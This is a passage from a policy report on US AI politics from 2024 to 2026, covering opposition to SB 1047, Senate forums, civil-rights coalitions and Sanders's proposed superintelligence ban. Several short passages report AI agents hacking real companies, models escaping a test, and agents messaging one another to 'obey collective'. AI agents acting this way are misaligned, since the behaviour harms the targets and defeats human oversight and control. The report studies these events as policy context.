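On August 15, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes them repeating the charge about "hypothetical existential risks". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, opposed the bill in a separate statement.

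Wiener weakened the bill that same day. He dropped a planned new agency and the threat of perjury charges, and he limited when the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that Anthropic had suggested several of these changes. On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still urged the speaker of the State Assembly to stop the amended bill.

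The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law covering only the largest models could create a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, whether it made critical decisions and whether it handled sensitive data. Yet he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The message does not contain the words "existential" or "hypothetical".

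### Why they opposed it

The objections changed over those weeks:

| Objection | Lofgren, August 7 | Lofgren and Eshoo, August 19 | Newsom, September 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The science is too immature | Yes | Yes | In part |
| The bill neglects present harms | Yes | Yes | In part: it ignores how people use a system |
| It discourages open-source models | Yes | Yes | No |
| It threatens innovation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
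| It could entrench the largest companies | No | Yes | No |
| The federal government should act instead | No | Yes | No |

The critics' influence is clearest in the letter of August 19. Lofgren and Eshoo cited Bender's October 2023 testimony to the House Science Committee, which they said "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047." They cited a paper by Raji and Dobbe for the claim that safety researchers disagree about basic terms. They also warned that the few firms covered by the bill might sway the regulators, a version of the capture argument from the previous section. Two members of Congress thus used the work of prominent AI-ethics researchers against a bill that safety groups wanted, which is a cost by the first section's definition.

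They might not have supported the bill even without that work. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented Silicon Valley, and Lofgren wrote that technology drives prosperity "particularly" in the Bay Area. Government Technology observed that the eight Democrats' arguments echoed those of Meta and of venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. The other five signatories came from San Diego, the Los Angeles area, Orange County and the Sacramento suburbs, so local industry explains their position less well. They may have deferred to Lofgren, whose committee had jurisdiction over AI. Thirty-two of California's 40 House Democrats at the time did not sign.

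Worries about open source are a serious alternative explanation, and some of the people who held them were neither industry lobbyists nor opponents of regulation. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that his organization favored AI regulation but feared this bill would shut out academics and nonprofits that build on other people's models. He compared it to banning raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them. Mozilla is one of the foundations behind Humanity AI and has supported Raji's research, so safety groups did lose a potential ally, but the reason Surman gave was unrelated to longtermism.

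Lofgren had signed the letter to NIST two months before Wiener introduced the full bill, so she did not invent her doubts about measurement as an excuse. She and Eshoo also reminded the speaker that they had defended California's privacy laws from federal preemption despite industry opposition, so they had not always sided with the companies.

Their complaint about neglected harms is harder to accept in full. Wiener had told Lofgren about AB 2930 on August 11. Eight days later, she and Eshoo wrote that they would support a more targeted approach to "real-world harm", but they did not mention AB 2930 or any other bill on Wiener's list. AB 2930 died at the end of the month. Members of Congress rarely comment on state bills, so their silence proves little, but AB 2930 was an obvious alternative to recommend if their main worry was that SB 1047 neglected discrimination.

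The critique probably strengthened an opposition that would have formed without it. Besides her sentence about existential risk, Lofgren had objections on open source, the economy and untested standards. Without those objections, it is hard to imagine her asking for a veto merely because a bill on one danger didn't address another. Bender's and Raji's work mattered most to the argument about evidence, because it gave two Democrats from technology districts a scholarly reason to doubt the danger. The cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026 have made part of that danger much less hypothetical.

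The distraction argument also helped business groups, which could now quote a senior Democrat making it. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, repeated Lofgren's sentence about existential risks in an article on its campaign against the bill. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) cited the eight House Democrats and called mass-casualty harms from AI "theoretical". But in *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told the House Democrats that they were the ones echoing industry talking points, and that his group worked on deepfakes and civil liberties as well as catastrophic risk.

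We can't tell from the reasons Newsom gave how much the House Democrats influenced him. His objection about where people use a system resembles the AI-ethics community's view that harm depends on context. He also opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Andreessen publicly thanked him for choosing economic growth over "doomerism", but that praise isn't evidence of why Newsom made his decision.

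Safety groups kept trying to work with the Democrats who had opposed them. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked those members to lead in Congress on the parts of the bill they had liked, MacKenzie recounts in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. Lofgren and Eshoo had praised its public reporting, its whistleblower protections and CalCompute. In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which contained all three but dropped the broad liability for catastrophic harm. He had evidently objected more to the contents of SB 1047 than to its supporters.

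### What staffers have said

Few Democratic staffers have spoken publicly about the critique. Politico's articles quote spokespeople defending their senators' independence and outsiders describing what staff believed, but they quote no Democratic aide who turned a safety group away because of its philosophy or donors. An aide who did so would have little reason to tell a reporter.

Two of the outsiders blamed the way safety advocates lobbied. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, had heard rumors that the advocates were "having trouble getting through". He said people found them arrogant and hard to relate to because they demanded radical change, while people in Washington expect modest, concrete requests. An anonymous researcher in AI and biosecurity said that "scary hyperbole" could impress a policymaker for two meetings, but that interest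 would then fade unless the advocate suggested something the policymaker could do. Policymakers could lose patience with such an advocate whether or not they accepted the danger. These accounts date from 2023, before safety groups had a bill like SB 1047 to offer.

The letters are better evidence of what staff thought. Lofgren and Eshoo told the Assembly speaker that they had reached their view "in no small part" through the science committee's Democratic staff, who had written a memo on the amendments. Their letter complained of "significant disagreement within the AI safety field of scope, taxonomies, and definitions", repeating the wording of the letter to NIST from eight months earlier. The August 2024 version added a footnote citing Raji and Dobbe. Someone on the staff had evidently kept the sentence and found the critics' work useful in supporting it. But Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that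 the same staff were also in constant contact with companies, open-source developers and venture capitalists.

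## Have civil-rights organizations kept their distance from safety groups?

Civil-rights organizations were working on unfair computer systems before most safety groups existed. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that now has more than 240 national member groups, published civil-rights principles for "big data" in 2014. Many Democrats look to civil-rights organizations on questions of discrimination, and the organizations' support would help a bill on dangerous AI models. But their main AI documents from 2023 to 2026 contain very little about catastrophic risk.

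Civil-rights organizations' silence toward safety groups could mean several things. An organization might refuse to work with them because it objects to their philosophy or donors, which would count as harm from the critique. It might have no objection to them but consider runaway AI outside its own work. Or it might welcome their help against discrimination without helping them in return. Public documents show whom an organization blames and which groups it will sign statements with, but not which emails it ignored.

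### Schumer's Insight Forums

In the fall of 2023, Chuck Schumer held nine private meetings, the AI Insight Forums, where more than 150 experts told senators how they thought Congress should handle AI. His co-hosts, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, by the journalist Gabby Miller (2023), records who attended each meeting and what they argued about.

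More than 65 senators went to the first meeting, where they could listen but not ask questions. The participants included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, along with Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference, Janet Murguía of the Latino organization UnidosUS, and Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. About 60% of the participants came from well-known technology companies. Later meetings were more mixed. Of the 108 people who had attended by the sixth, 44 came from industry and nearly 40 from civil society, a category that includes think tanks such as the conservative Heritage Foundation.

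Civil-rights organizations took part in at least six of the nine meetings, sometimes alongside safety advocates. On October 24, Derrick Johnson, the president of the NAACP, attended the same session as Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Marc Andreessen also attended, a week after publishing a manifesto that seemed to equate regulating AI with murder. Miller reported that the greatest tension that day was over how much regulation would be reasonable. Safety groups and civil-rights groups both favor far more regulation than Andreessen does.

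The eighth meeting, on December 6, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Schumer asked everyone there for their p(doom), the scene that opens Bender and Hanna's book. None of the large civil-rights organizations was among the 17 participants, but the AFL-CIO's technology institute and Data & Society, a research group in the AI-ethics community, sent their directors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, noticed that several people put the chance of doom at zero. He told Miller that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. If he was right, the participants who stood to profit from AI mostly dismissed the risk of doom, which counts against the charge that talk of doom serves the industry.

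Two of the written statements show how far apart the camps were on the need for new kinds of law. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's work. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI, and that the approach of the last fifty years would not be adequate for such systems.

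Janet Haven, director of Data & Society, made the distraction argument to the Senate in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023). She wrote that doomsday scenarios "should not distract Congress" from harms Americans were already suffering, and she saw no empirical evidence that would justify making them lawmakers' main concern. She described doomsday as one possible risk among many and thought existing approaches to regulation would work well, without a separate kind for that risk.

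Haven still wrote that a doomsday situation was "to be sure, a risk". She wanted Congress to require testing, evaluation and reporting, partly because those rules would help with both kinds of harm. Testing had already shown that a model could help invent poisons. She also wanted people to be able to reject a system that failed its tests. She argued that this option would protect a tenant from a bad screening program, and that anyone afraid of an existential threat would need it too.

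The testing rules she asked for have held up better than her assessment of the evidence. One of her examples of an unsupported scenario was a very powerful machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In 2026, OpenAI's agents found unknown software flaws and used them against real companies. The attacks caused no power outages, but the scenario is no longer purely hypothetical. Her rules would be more useful now than they were then, but they would also have to cover containment, because OpenAI's models escaped during a test.

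The forums also provide a little of the evidence that the distraction argument usually lacks, because they left a record of how senators spent their limited time. One of the nine meetings was about doomsday scenarios, and it lasted two hours. Apart from the hosts, only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, attended any part of it. The meeting on "high impact" uses of AI, which covered hiring, housing, banking, policing and health care, also lasted two hours, and workers, elections and privacy each had a separate meeting.

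The people who attended the "high impact" meeting complained that companies were taking up the time that civil-rights advocates wanted. Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity, said she ran out of time to answer the banks, whose representatives had dwelt on the benefits of AI. Several people told Miller that the chief executive of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, had talked a good deal. One could also object that a remote danger had as much time as discrimination in half a dozen industries, but the attendees didn't complain about that.

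### The Senate roadmap

The four hosts published their conclusions on May 15, 2024. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, as they called themselves, gave their 31-page roadmap the title *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that Congress work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense. On most other subjects they asked the Senate's committees to consider, explore or investigate:

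| Subject | What the four senators wrote |
|---|---|
| Bias | They acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" |
| Existing civil-rights law | It should apply to AI, and committees should look for gaps |
| Privacy | They supported a strong federal law |
| Testing before release | Committees should work out when to require it |
| Artificial general intelligence | Committees should define it and estimate how likely and how dangerous it is |
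| AI Safety Institute | Congress should fund it |

The senators listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the dangers that had brought them together, although they avoided the word "extinction" and Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* reported that the roadmap made no mention of extinction risks. The last three rows of the table are also subjects that safety advocates care about. Neither side got a bill, but safety advocates arguably got more from the roadmap than civil-rights groups did, since the sentence on bias doesn't even require anyone to accept that bias exists.

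Civil-rights groups were angry at the Senate's AI roadmap, and some objected to its focus on industry. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects reactions from more than a dozen organizations. In it, Cody Venzke of the ACLU repeated the sentence about disparate impact and replied, "This is not enough." Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared the roadmap to a treadmill. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, thought it might have been written by Altman and industry lobbyists. Wiley was gentler in the Leadership Conference's *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship*, calling it a "first small step" but adding that the attention to innovation and industry overshadowed real harms.

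None of the civil-rights groups, which wanted more regulation, blamed safety advocates. The people who worried about alarmism that week wanted less regulation. The complaint about "apocalyptic risks" in Miller and Hendrix's collection comes from Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. He disliked the suggestions that Congress might restrict exports of powerful AI systems or classify some of them as it does nuclear secrets. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was pleased to find no "AI scaremongering" in the roadmap.

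Some of the demands would have suited a safety group. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, asked for rules making companies "demonstrate products are safe before they release them". They were thinking mainly of ordinary people a bad product might hurt, but a company that had to prove its model safe would also have to consider whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

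### Whom the Shadow Report blames

About a week after the roadmap came out, AI Now, the online racial-justice organization Color Of Change and eleven other groups published *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), which they called a "shadow report" to the Senate's. The other groups included the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Friends of the Earth. The shadow report lists 206 publications in eleven categories, from racial justice to climate change, to show that Congress already had the evidence it needed to act. Emily Bender was among the academics who signed it.

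If these groups had widely adopted the critique of longtermism, one would expect to find it here. Several of the authors knew the AI-ethics literature well, and they were furious about who had captured the Senate's attention. Yet they never mention effective altruism or longtermism, or use the word TESCREAL, although Gebru and Torres had published their paper on it the month before. They use "existential fight" to mean the fight against climate change.

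They blame the technology industry and Schumer. By their account, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023, and Schumer had taken more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from the sector. More than 80 of his former staffers had gone to work for large technology companies, according to a newspaper investigation they cite. They also blame him for blocking antitrust bills in 2022. They group Musk, Altman and Andreessen together as rich, self-serving industry voices with products to sell, even though Musk had signed the pause letter and Andreessen despised what it stood for.

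The authors viewed some efforts associated with the safety movement favorably. In a timeline meant to shame Congress, they list Britain's AI Safety Summit among the occasions when governments "sprung into action", even though critics had complained that the summit gave too much time to existential risk. Their reading list on consumer protection includes both Bender's appeal to policymakers not to fall for "distractions" and *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warn about losing control of AI. The authors probably would not have recommended the second paper to senators if they had regarded its writers as cranks.

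They come closest to the critique when discussing a federal advisory board on AI "safety and security" that included company executives. They accuse the companies of deciding what counts as safe, and for whom. This resembles the complaint that "safety" has come to mean the wrong thing, but they again blame companies.

Paromita Shah, who co-wrote the "Shadow Report", did make the distraction argument when she spoke for herself. In Hendrix (2024), *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*, an interview with her and three co-authors, she said that "we've been stuck in a conversation about existential threats" and asked whether AI was going to turn into the Terminator. Shah runs Just Futures Law, which works on immigration and surveillance, and she wanted Congress to ask instead about software that helps decide whom the government deports. She also wanted less talk of geopolitical wars. Nasser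 Eledroos of Color Of Change similarly said that rivalry with China was overshadowing civil rights.

Shah clearly thought that talk of extinction had drawn some attention away from her cause. It's less clear why the Shadow Report leaves this point out. Its contributors wrote it in a few days in a shared online document, so they may have omitted the point in the rush. But they included the careers of Schumer's former staffers, which suggests that safety advocates ranked low among their grievances. Shah was complaining about the debate as a whole. She named no safety group and didn't suggest refusing to work with one.

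### The letter of July 2026

Two years later, House Democrats had a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Two of its three co-chairs, Valerie Foushee and Ted Lieu, had criticized safety advocates' priorities in 2023. The third was Josh Gottheimer.

On July 16, 2026, the Leadership Conference and 29 other organizations told the co-chairs what they wanted in any comprehensive AI law. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) contains these main demands:

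- Companies must test AI systems for bias, with independent audits, in housing, employment, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits.
- Both the developers of AI systems and the organizations that use them must be liable for disparate impact.
- The law must protect people's data and limit how much of it companies collect and keep.
- The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and the people harmed must all be able to enforce the law.
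- Congress must pay for job training and AI literacy.
- Congress must not preempt state AI laws.

Under the legal standard of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. Suppose a company's hiring software learns from its past hires, most of whom were white. The software then recommends 300 of every 1,000 white applicants for an interview, but only 150 of every 1,000 equally qualified Black applicants. Nobody programmed it to consider race. Under disparate impact, the rejected Black applicants could sue over the gap, and the company would have to justify its software. If the law required proof of intent, they would have to show that someone at the company wanted to exclude them, and would almost certainly lose.

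The signers wrote that the Trump administration was trying to eliminate the standard. They warned that eliminating it would reward ignorance, because a company that never tested its software for bias could more easily claim that it meant no harm. They argued that any service as powerful as AI should be "held to a higher standard of ..."

The letter uses "safety" in its everyday sense and doesn't mention extinction, biological weapons or loss of control, even though the signers sent it in the same month that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But their point about ignorance applies just as well to catastrophic risk, because a developer that doesn't check whether its model can break into computers can also truthfully say it didn't know. A Democrat who accepts this reasoning for hiring software will find it hard to reject for cyberattacks.

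The demand about preemption helps both camps more directly, because a federal law broad enough to override a state's rules on hiring software could easily override California's SB 53 too. Civil-rights and safety groups had opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation

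The signers include the American Federation of Teachers, Asian Americans Advancing Justice, Color Of Change, Data & Society, and the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, ARI asked California's House Democrats to take up parts of the bill in Congress.

ARI's aims make it a safety group, though a fairly broad one, and in 2026 it also opposed the federal draft that would have traded many state laws for new safety rules. Leicht links ARI to Public First, the super PAC network that Anthropic has helped fund, and critics of the safety movement usually object to such connections. The link doesn't show who pays ARI's own staff. Color Of Change had co-written a report criticizing technology companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, but it still signed alongside ARI.

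Perhaps Color Of Change didn't know or didn't check. Organizations sign many joint letters, usually by replying to an email, and they endorse the text rather than the other signers. The Leadership Conference's decision is more informative because it organized the letter and had to choose whose names to include. If effective altruism or money from AI companies had made safety groups unacceptable as cosigners, the Leadership Conference could have left ARI out without losing anything.

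ARI was the only prominent safety group to sign. The Future of Life Institute, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Center for AI Safety did not. Their absence is weak evidence of a snub, because the NAACP and the ACLU didn't sign separately either, even though the Leadership Conference's letterhead lists the heads of both on the coalition's board. The missing safety groups may have declined, or nobody may have asked them.

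Different people organized the Shadow Report, which no prominent safety group signed, and the 2026 letter, so comparing the two is weaker evidence that relations have improved than it seems. AI Now, long one of the industry's harshest critics, helped lead the Shadow Report, while the letter came from the Leadership Conference, a mainstream coalition used to working with almost anybody. Still, Access Now, Color Of Change, Fight for the Future and the investor group Open MIC signed both. Demand Progress signed the Shadow Report, and its lobbying arm signed the letter. By July 2026, at least these five had no settled objection to signing alongside a safety group.

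The civil-rights groups got ARI's signature without adding a sentence about dangerous models to the letter. ARI endorsed a long list of demands about discrimination, privacy and jobs, while Data & Society could sign the whole letter without changing anything Haven had told the Senate in 2023. Signing may not have been a sacrifice for ARI, since it was fighting preemption anyway. It was also a sensible answer to Lieu, who had wanted to hear about bias from people who worried about catastrophe. ARI, one of their organizations, had now asked him for mandatory bias testing.

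### Refusal or indifference?

In these documents, Haven's statement and Shah's interview come closest to a rebuke. Both women objected to how much attention existential risk was getting, but neither called for a boycott of the people working on it. Haven even tried to persuade those people that her policies would serve their purposes. A civil-rights group may have turned a safety group away in private, but a general policy of doing so is unlikely, since ARI appears on the letter.

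Indifference fits the evidence better, and it has causes unrelated to longtermism. The National Fair Housing Alliance exists to fight housing discrimination. In 2026 the federal government was trying to abolish disparate impact, the legal standard on which much of that fight depends. One would expect the Alliance to spend its time with House Democrats on that issue, whatever its staff believed about superintelligence.

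The critique may still have made it easier for civil-rights organizations to be indifferent to safety groups. A policy director who has read that warnings of extinction are a billionaire's fantasy can delete a safety group's email without feeling that she has neglected anything. One could check this by looking at how these organizations treat other dangers outside their usual work. If the Leadership Conference is equally quiet about pandemic preparedness or nuclear weapons, its silence on rogue AI needs no special explanation. If it often endorses bills on those subjects but avoids bills on advanced AI, the critique is a more likely cause.

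Leaving aside the Pro-Human Assembly, which the next section covers, the best example of civil-rights support for a bill against catastrophe is from 2024, when the National Organization for Women asked Newsom to sign SB 1047. The organization is part of the civil-rights establishment, with a seat on the Leadership Conference's board, and it backed the bill while Lofgren was calling the dangers it addressed hypothetical. It is only one group, though, and women's organizations may have found the bill easier to support than groups whose members were worried about predictive policing.

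A safety group might base its next proposal on the letter to the House commission, whose signers want independent audits, protection for state laws, and liability for developers even when they intended no harm. A bill could apply all three to biased hiring software and to models that can carry out cyberattacks, with separate tests for each. If the Leadership Conference declined to endorse the cyberattack provisions, its reasons would show more about the critique's influence than its silence has.

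## Why did Bernie Sanders and others on the left take up extinction risk?

Civil-rights organizations mostly left catastrophic risk alone, but Bernie Sanders, the best-known politician on the American left, made it one of his main causes. On September 3, 2026, Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who twice ran for the Democratic presidential nomination, called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, loosely AI that outthinks people at almost everything. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, joined him in the effort. Only two years earlier, eight House Democrats had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, partly because they thought the dangers it addressed were "hypothetical".

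### From data centers to superintelligence

Sanders was worried about AI well before the hacking by OpenAI's agents that summer. In the fall of 2025 his adviser Faiz Shakir, the founder of the left-wing media outlet More Perfect Union, complained of "an amazing lack of political discourse" about AI. By the following winter, Dan Kagan-Kans described Sanders in Transformer as "suddenly frantic". Sanders also heard from the safety movement directly when he held a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

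On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, spread its economic gains and stop it from raising utility bills. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) called it the first bill of its kind. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws protecting workers, the environment and humanity as a whole. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, quotes Sanders as fearing that Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes AI was already causing.

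A moratorium on new data centers would reduce extinction risk only indirectly. It would probably slow progress, because stronger models usually take more computing power to train. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, and nobody would have to test those models. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, complains that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez never defined "safe" or "effective" and had no plan for reaching an international treaty. He also quotes Nat Purser, who called the bill a "progressive policy grab bag".

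Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez gave different reasons for their bill. When they announced it, Sanders spoke at length about existential risk. According to Hashim, Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but she meant immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs, much as Kamala Harris had used it in London in 2023. Hashim expects Sanders to hand over leadership of left-wing populism to Ocasio-Cortez, and wonders whether left-wing populists will still worry about catastrophe under her.

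The worry is fair, but Ocasio-Cortez had put her name to a bill meant to protect "the future of humanity" alongside working families, privacy and civil rights. Her vote would help safety advocates even if she never gave a speech like Sanders's. The difference between them would matter if the bill were negotiated, because she might give up the provisions on catastrophe to save the ones on electricity.

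In June Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a national investment fund. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, he shifted to seeking a ban on artificial superintelligence. In the September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office quotes messages the agents sent one another, including "We should obey collective", and criticizes OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to notice the breach. It also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep their word.

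| | March bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's partner | Ocasio-Cortez | Casar |
| What would stop | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Superintelligence for good, and other advanced AI development for a time |
| What would end the pause | New laws on safety, jobs and wealth, and utility prices | A new federal department with safety rules and a way to review models |
| Policy abroad | Limits on chip exports | International agreements, backed by export controls |

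The hacking probably explains why Sanders shifted his focus from data centers to the models themselves, but it didn't convince him of extinction risk, which he had already cited in March as one of many reasons for a moratorium. By September the bill was about the danger of losing control, and the announcement no longer included the complaints about electricity.

On September 15, before the full text was out, Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that he attended an AI conference that week, evidently the same one, alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. Sanders and Bannon agree on very little else. Also on September 15, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, called developments in AI "incredibly alarming",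 though *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (Edwards, 2026) notes that he wasn't very specific about what the city could do.

### What the ban would do

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways. The first covers a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", such as by overthrowing the US government. The first definition is broader than the name suggests because it includes systems that only match human performance, which are closer to what most people call AGI.

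The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

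All other advanced AI development would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans to the department before starting work and need its approval before releasing anything publicly. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

Suppose a company trains a model for its own programmers and discovers that the model can do most of their research without help. SB 1047 would have let the company keep the model after testing it, provided the company took reasonable care. The Sanders bill would make it illegal to possess such a model, even on a computer with no outside connection.

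Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the ban would outlaw the leading companies' current products. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, but the sponsors' statements support its claim. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill bans both abilities. Reason adds that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

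Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. His assurance holds for a program that looks for tumors in scans, but not for the general models most people now mean by "AI". The bill would bring about something surprisingly close to what Gebru and Torres want, since narrow tools would stay legal while the race to AGI stopped. Sanders came to this position because he took the warnings of extinction seriously, whereas Gebru and Torres attack the people who give them.

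The Senate bill, S. 5493, is unlikely to pass the current Republican Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, so its sponsors can reintroduce it under friendlier committee chairs, though President Trump could still veto it. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked her party to put a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of its first-day agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

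Casar has since suggested starting with a narrower bill. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. A day later Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this alone might win Republican votes. It would need careful drafting, because the present bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it, and programmers everywhere already use AI to write code that goes into other AI systems.

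### The case against corporate power

The left-wing argument for taking up extinction risk starts from a complaint the left has made about many industries, that a few rich people are taking risks with everyone else's lives. It doesn't depend on how many people might live in the next million years. Sanders said that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. Casar called advanced AI "less regulated than the average food truck". In an interview quoted in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026), Casar asked Democrats to become "AI populists" on the side of workers who expect AI to enrich a few billionaires and leave millions of people "poorer, less safe and less free."

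The fullest version is *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), posted on November 14 on LessWrong, the rationalist forum. The writer, who posts as the manager of Mamdani's general-election campaign, had earlier worked at GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty and has long had effective altruists among its supporters. By November the writer was advising the Guardrails Alliance, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Guardrails Alliance* as a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions.

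In the essay, themayadecline mainly argues that any rule strong enough to make extinction much less likely, such as a pause or a ban, would also cost the AI companies a great deal of money. The companies will therefore resist it, and safety advocates shouldn't expect help from OpenAI or Anthropic when serious limits are proposed. themayadecline thinks Anthropic's reputation as the careful company is probably a "hollow branding exercise", citing the weak bill it circulated in 2026 and its decision to sell shares to the public. Because unions and the populist left have fought corporations for generations, themayadecline argues that the safety movement should learn from their message and tactics.

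themayadecline also has a reason to put present harms in the same campaign. A society would cope worse with a catastrophe if automated decisions had already cost people their health benefits, or if workers had lost their jobs without compensation. Laws against such harms would make society more resilient, and they would cost the same companies money. On this view, someone who fears extinction and someone who fears losing health coverage have a common opponent.

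The argument is a good guide to who will fight a strict law, and the companies' response to SB 1047 supports it. But a rule that hurts profits doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. A heavy tax on AI companies could pay for health care without making their models any less dangerous. Sanders's investment fund might even make regulation harder. If the fund held shares in the AI companies, the public would gain from their success, and Congress would have a new reason to regulate them less strictly.

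The bigger difficulty is that AI populists and many safety advocates disagree about what the problem is. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics by the director of the progressive Higher Ground Institute, lists populists separately from both the safety and the ethics camps. Gage writes that populists think the problem is "who controls AI, not the technology." Many safety advocates think nobody could control a superintelligent machine. If they are right, moving it from a billionaire to a public agency wouldn't protect anyone.

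Sanders uses both arguments. He wants the public, not the oligarchs, to decide about AI, and he wants to ban systems that humanity can't fully control. The two demands align as long as private companies build the most powerful models, but they would diverge if the government started its own laboratory with union jobs, clean power and no shareholders. A populist might see that as a victory, while a safety advocate would still want to know how the government planned to keep the AI from escaping. The Sanders bill applies to any "person or entity", so its sponsors have followed the safety movement on this point.

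### Does the left refuse to take AI seriously?

Kagan-Kans started a public argument by charging that the left had refused to engage with AI. He began with a remark by Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment at OpenAI, that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. He argues that writers on the left decided a language model only guesses the next word and then stopped asking what the models could do. He compares them to conservatives who dismissed global warming because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. Both groups take a true description of a mechanism as proof that its effects must be small.

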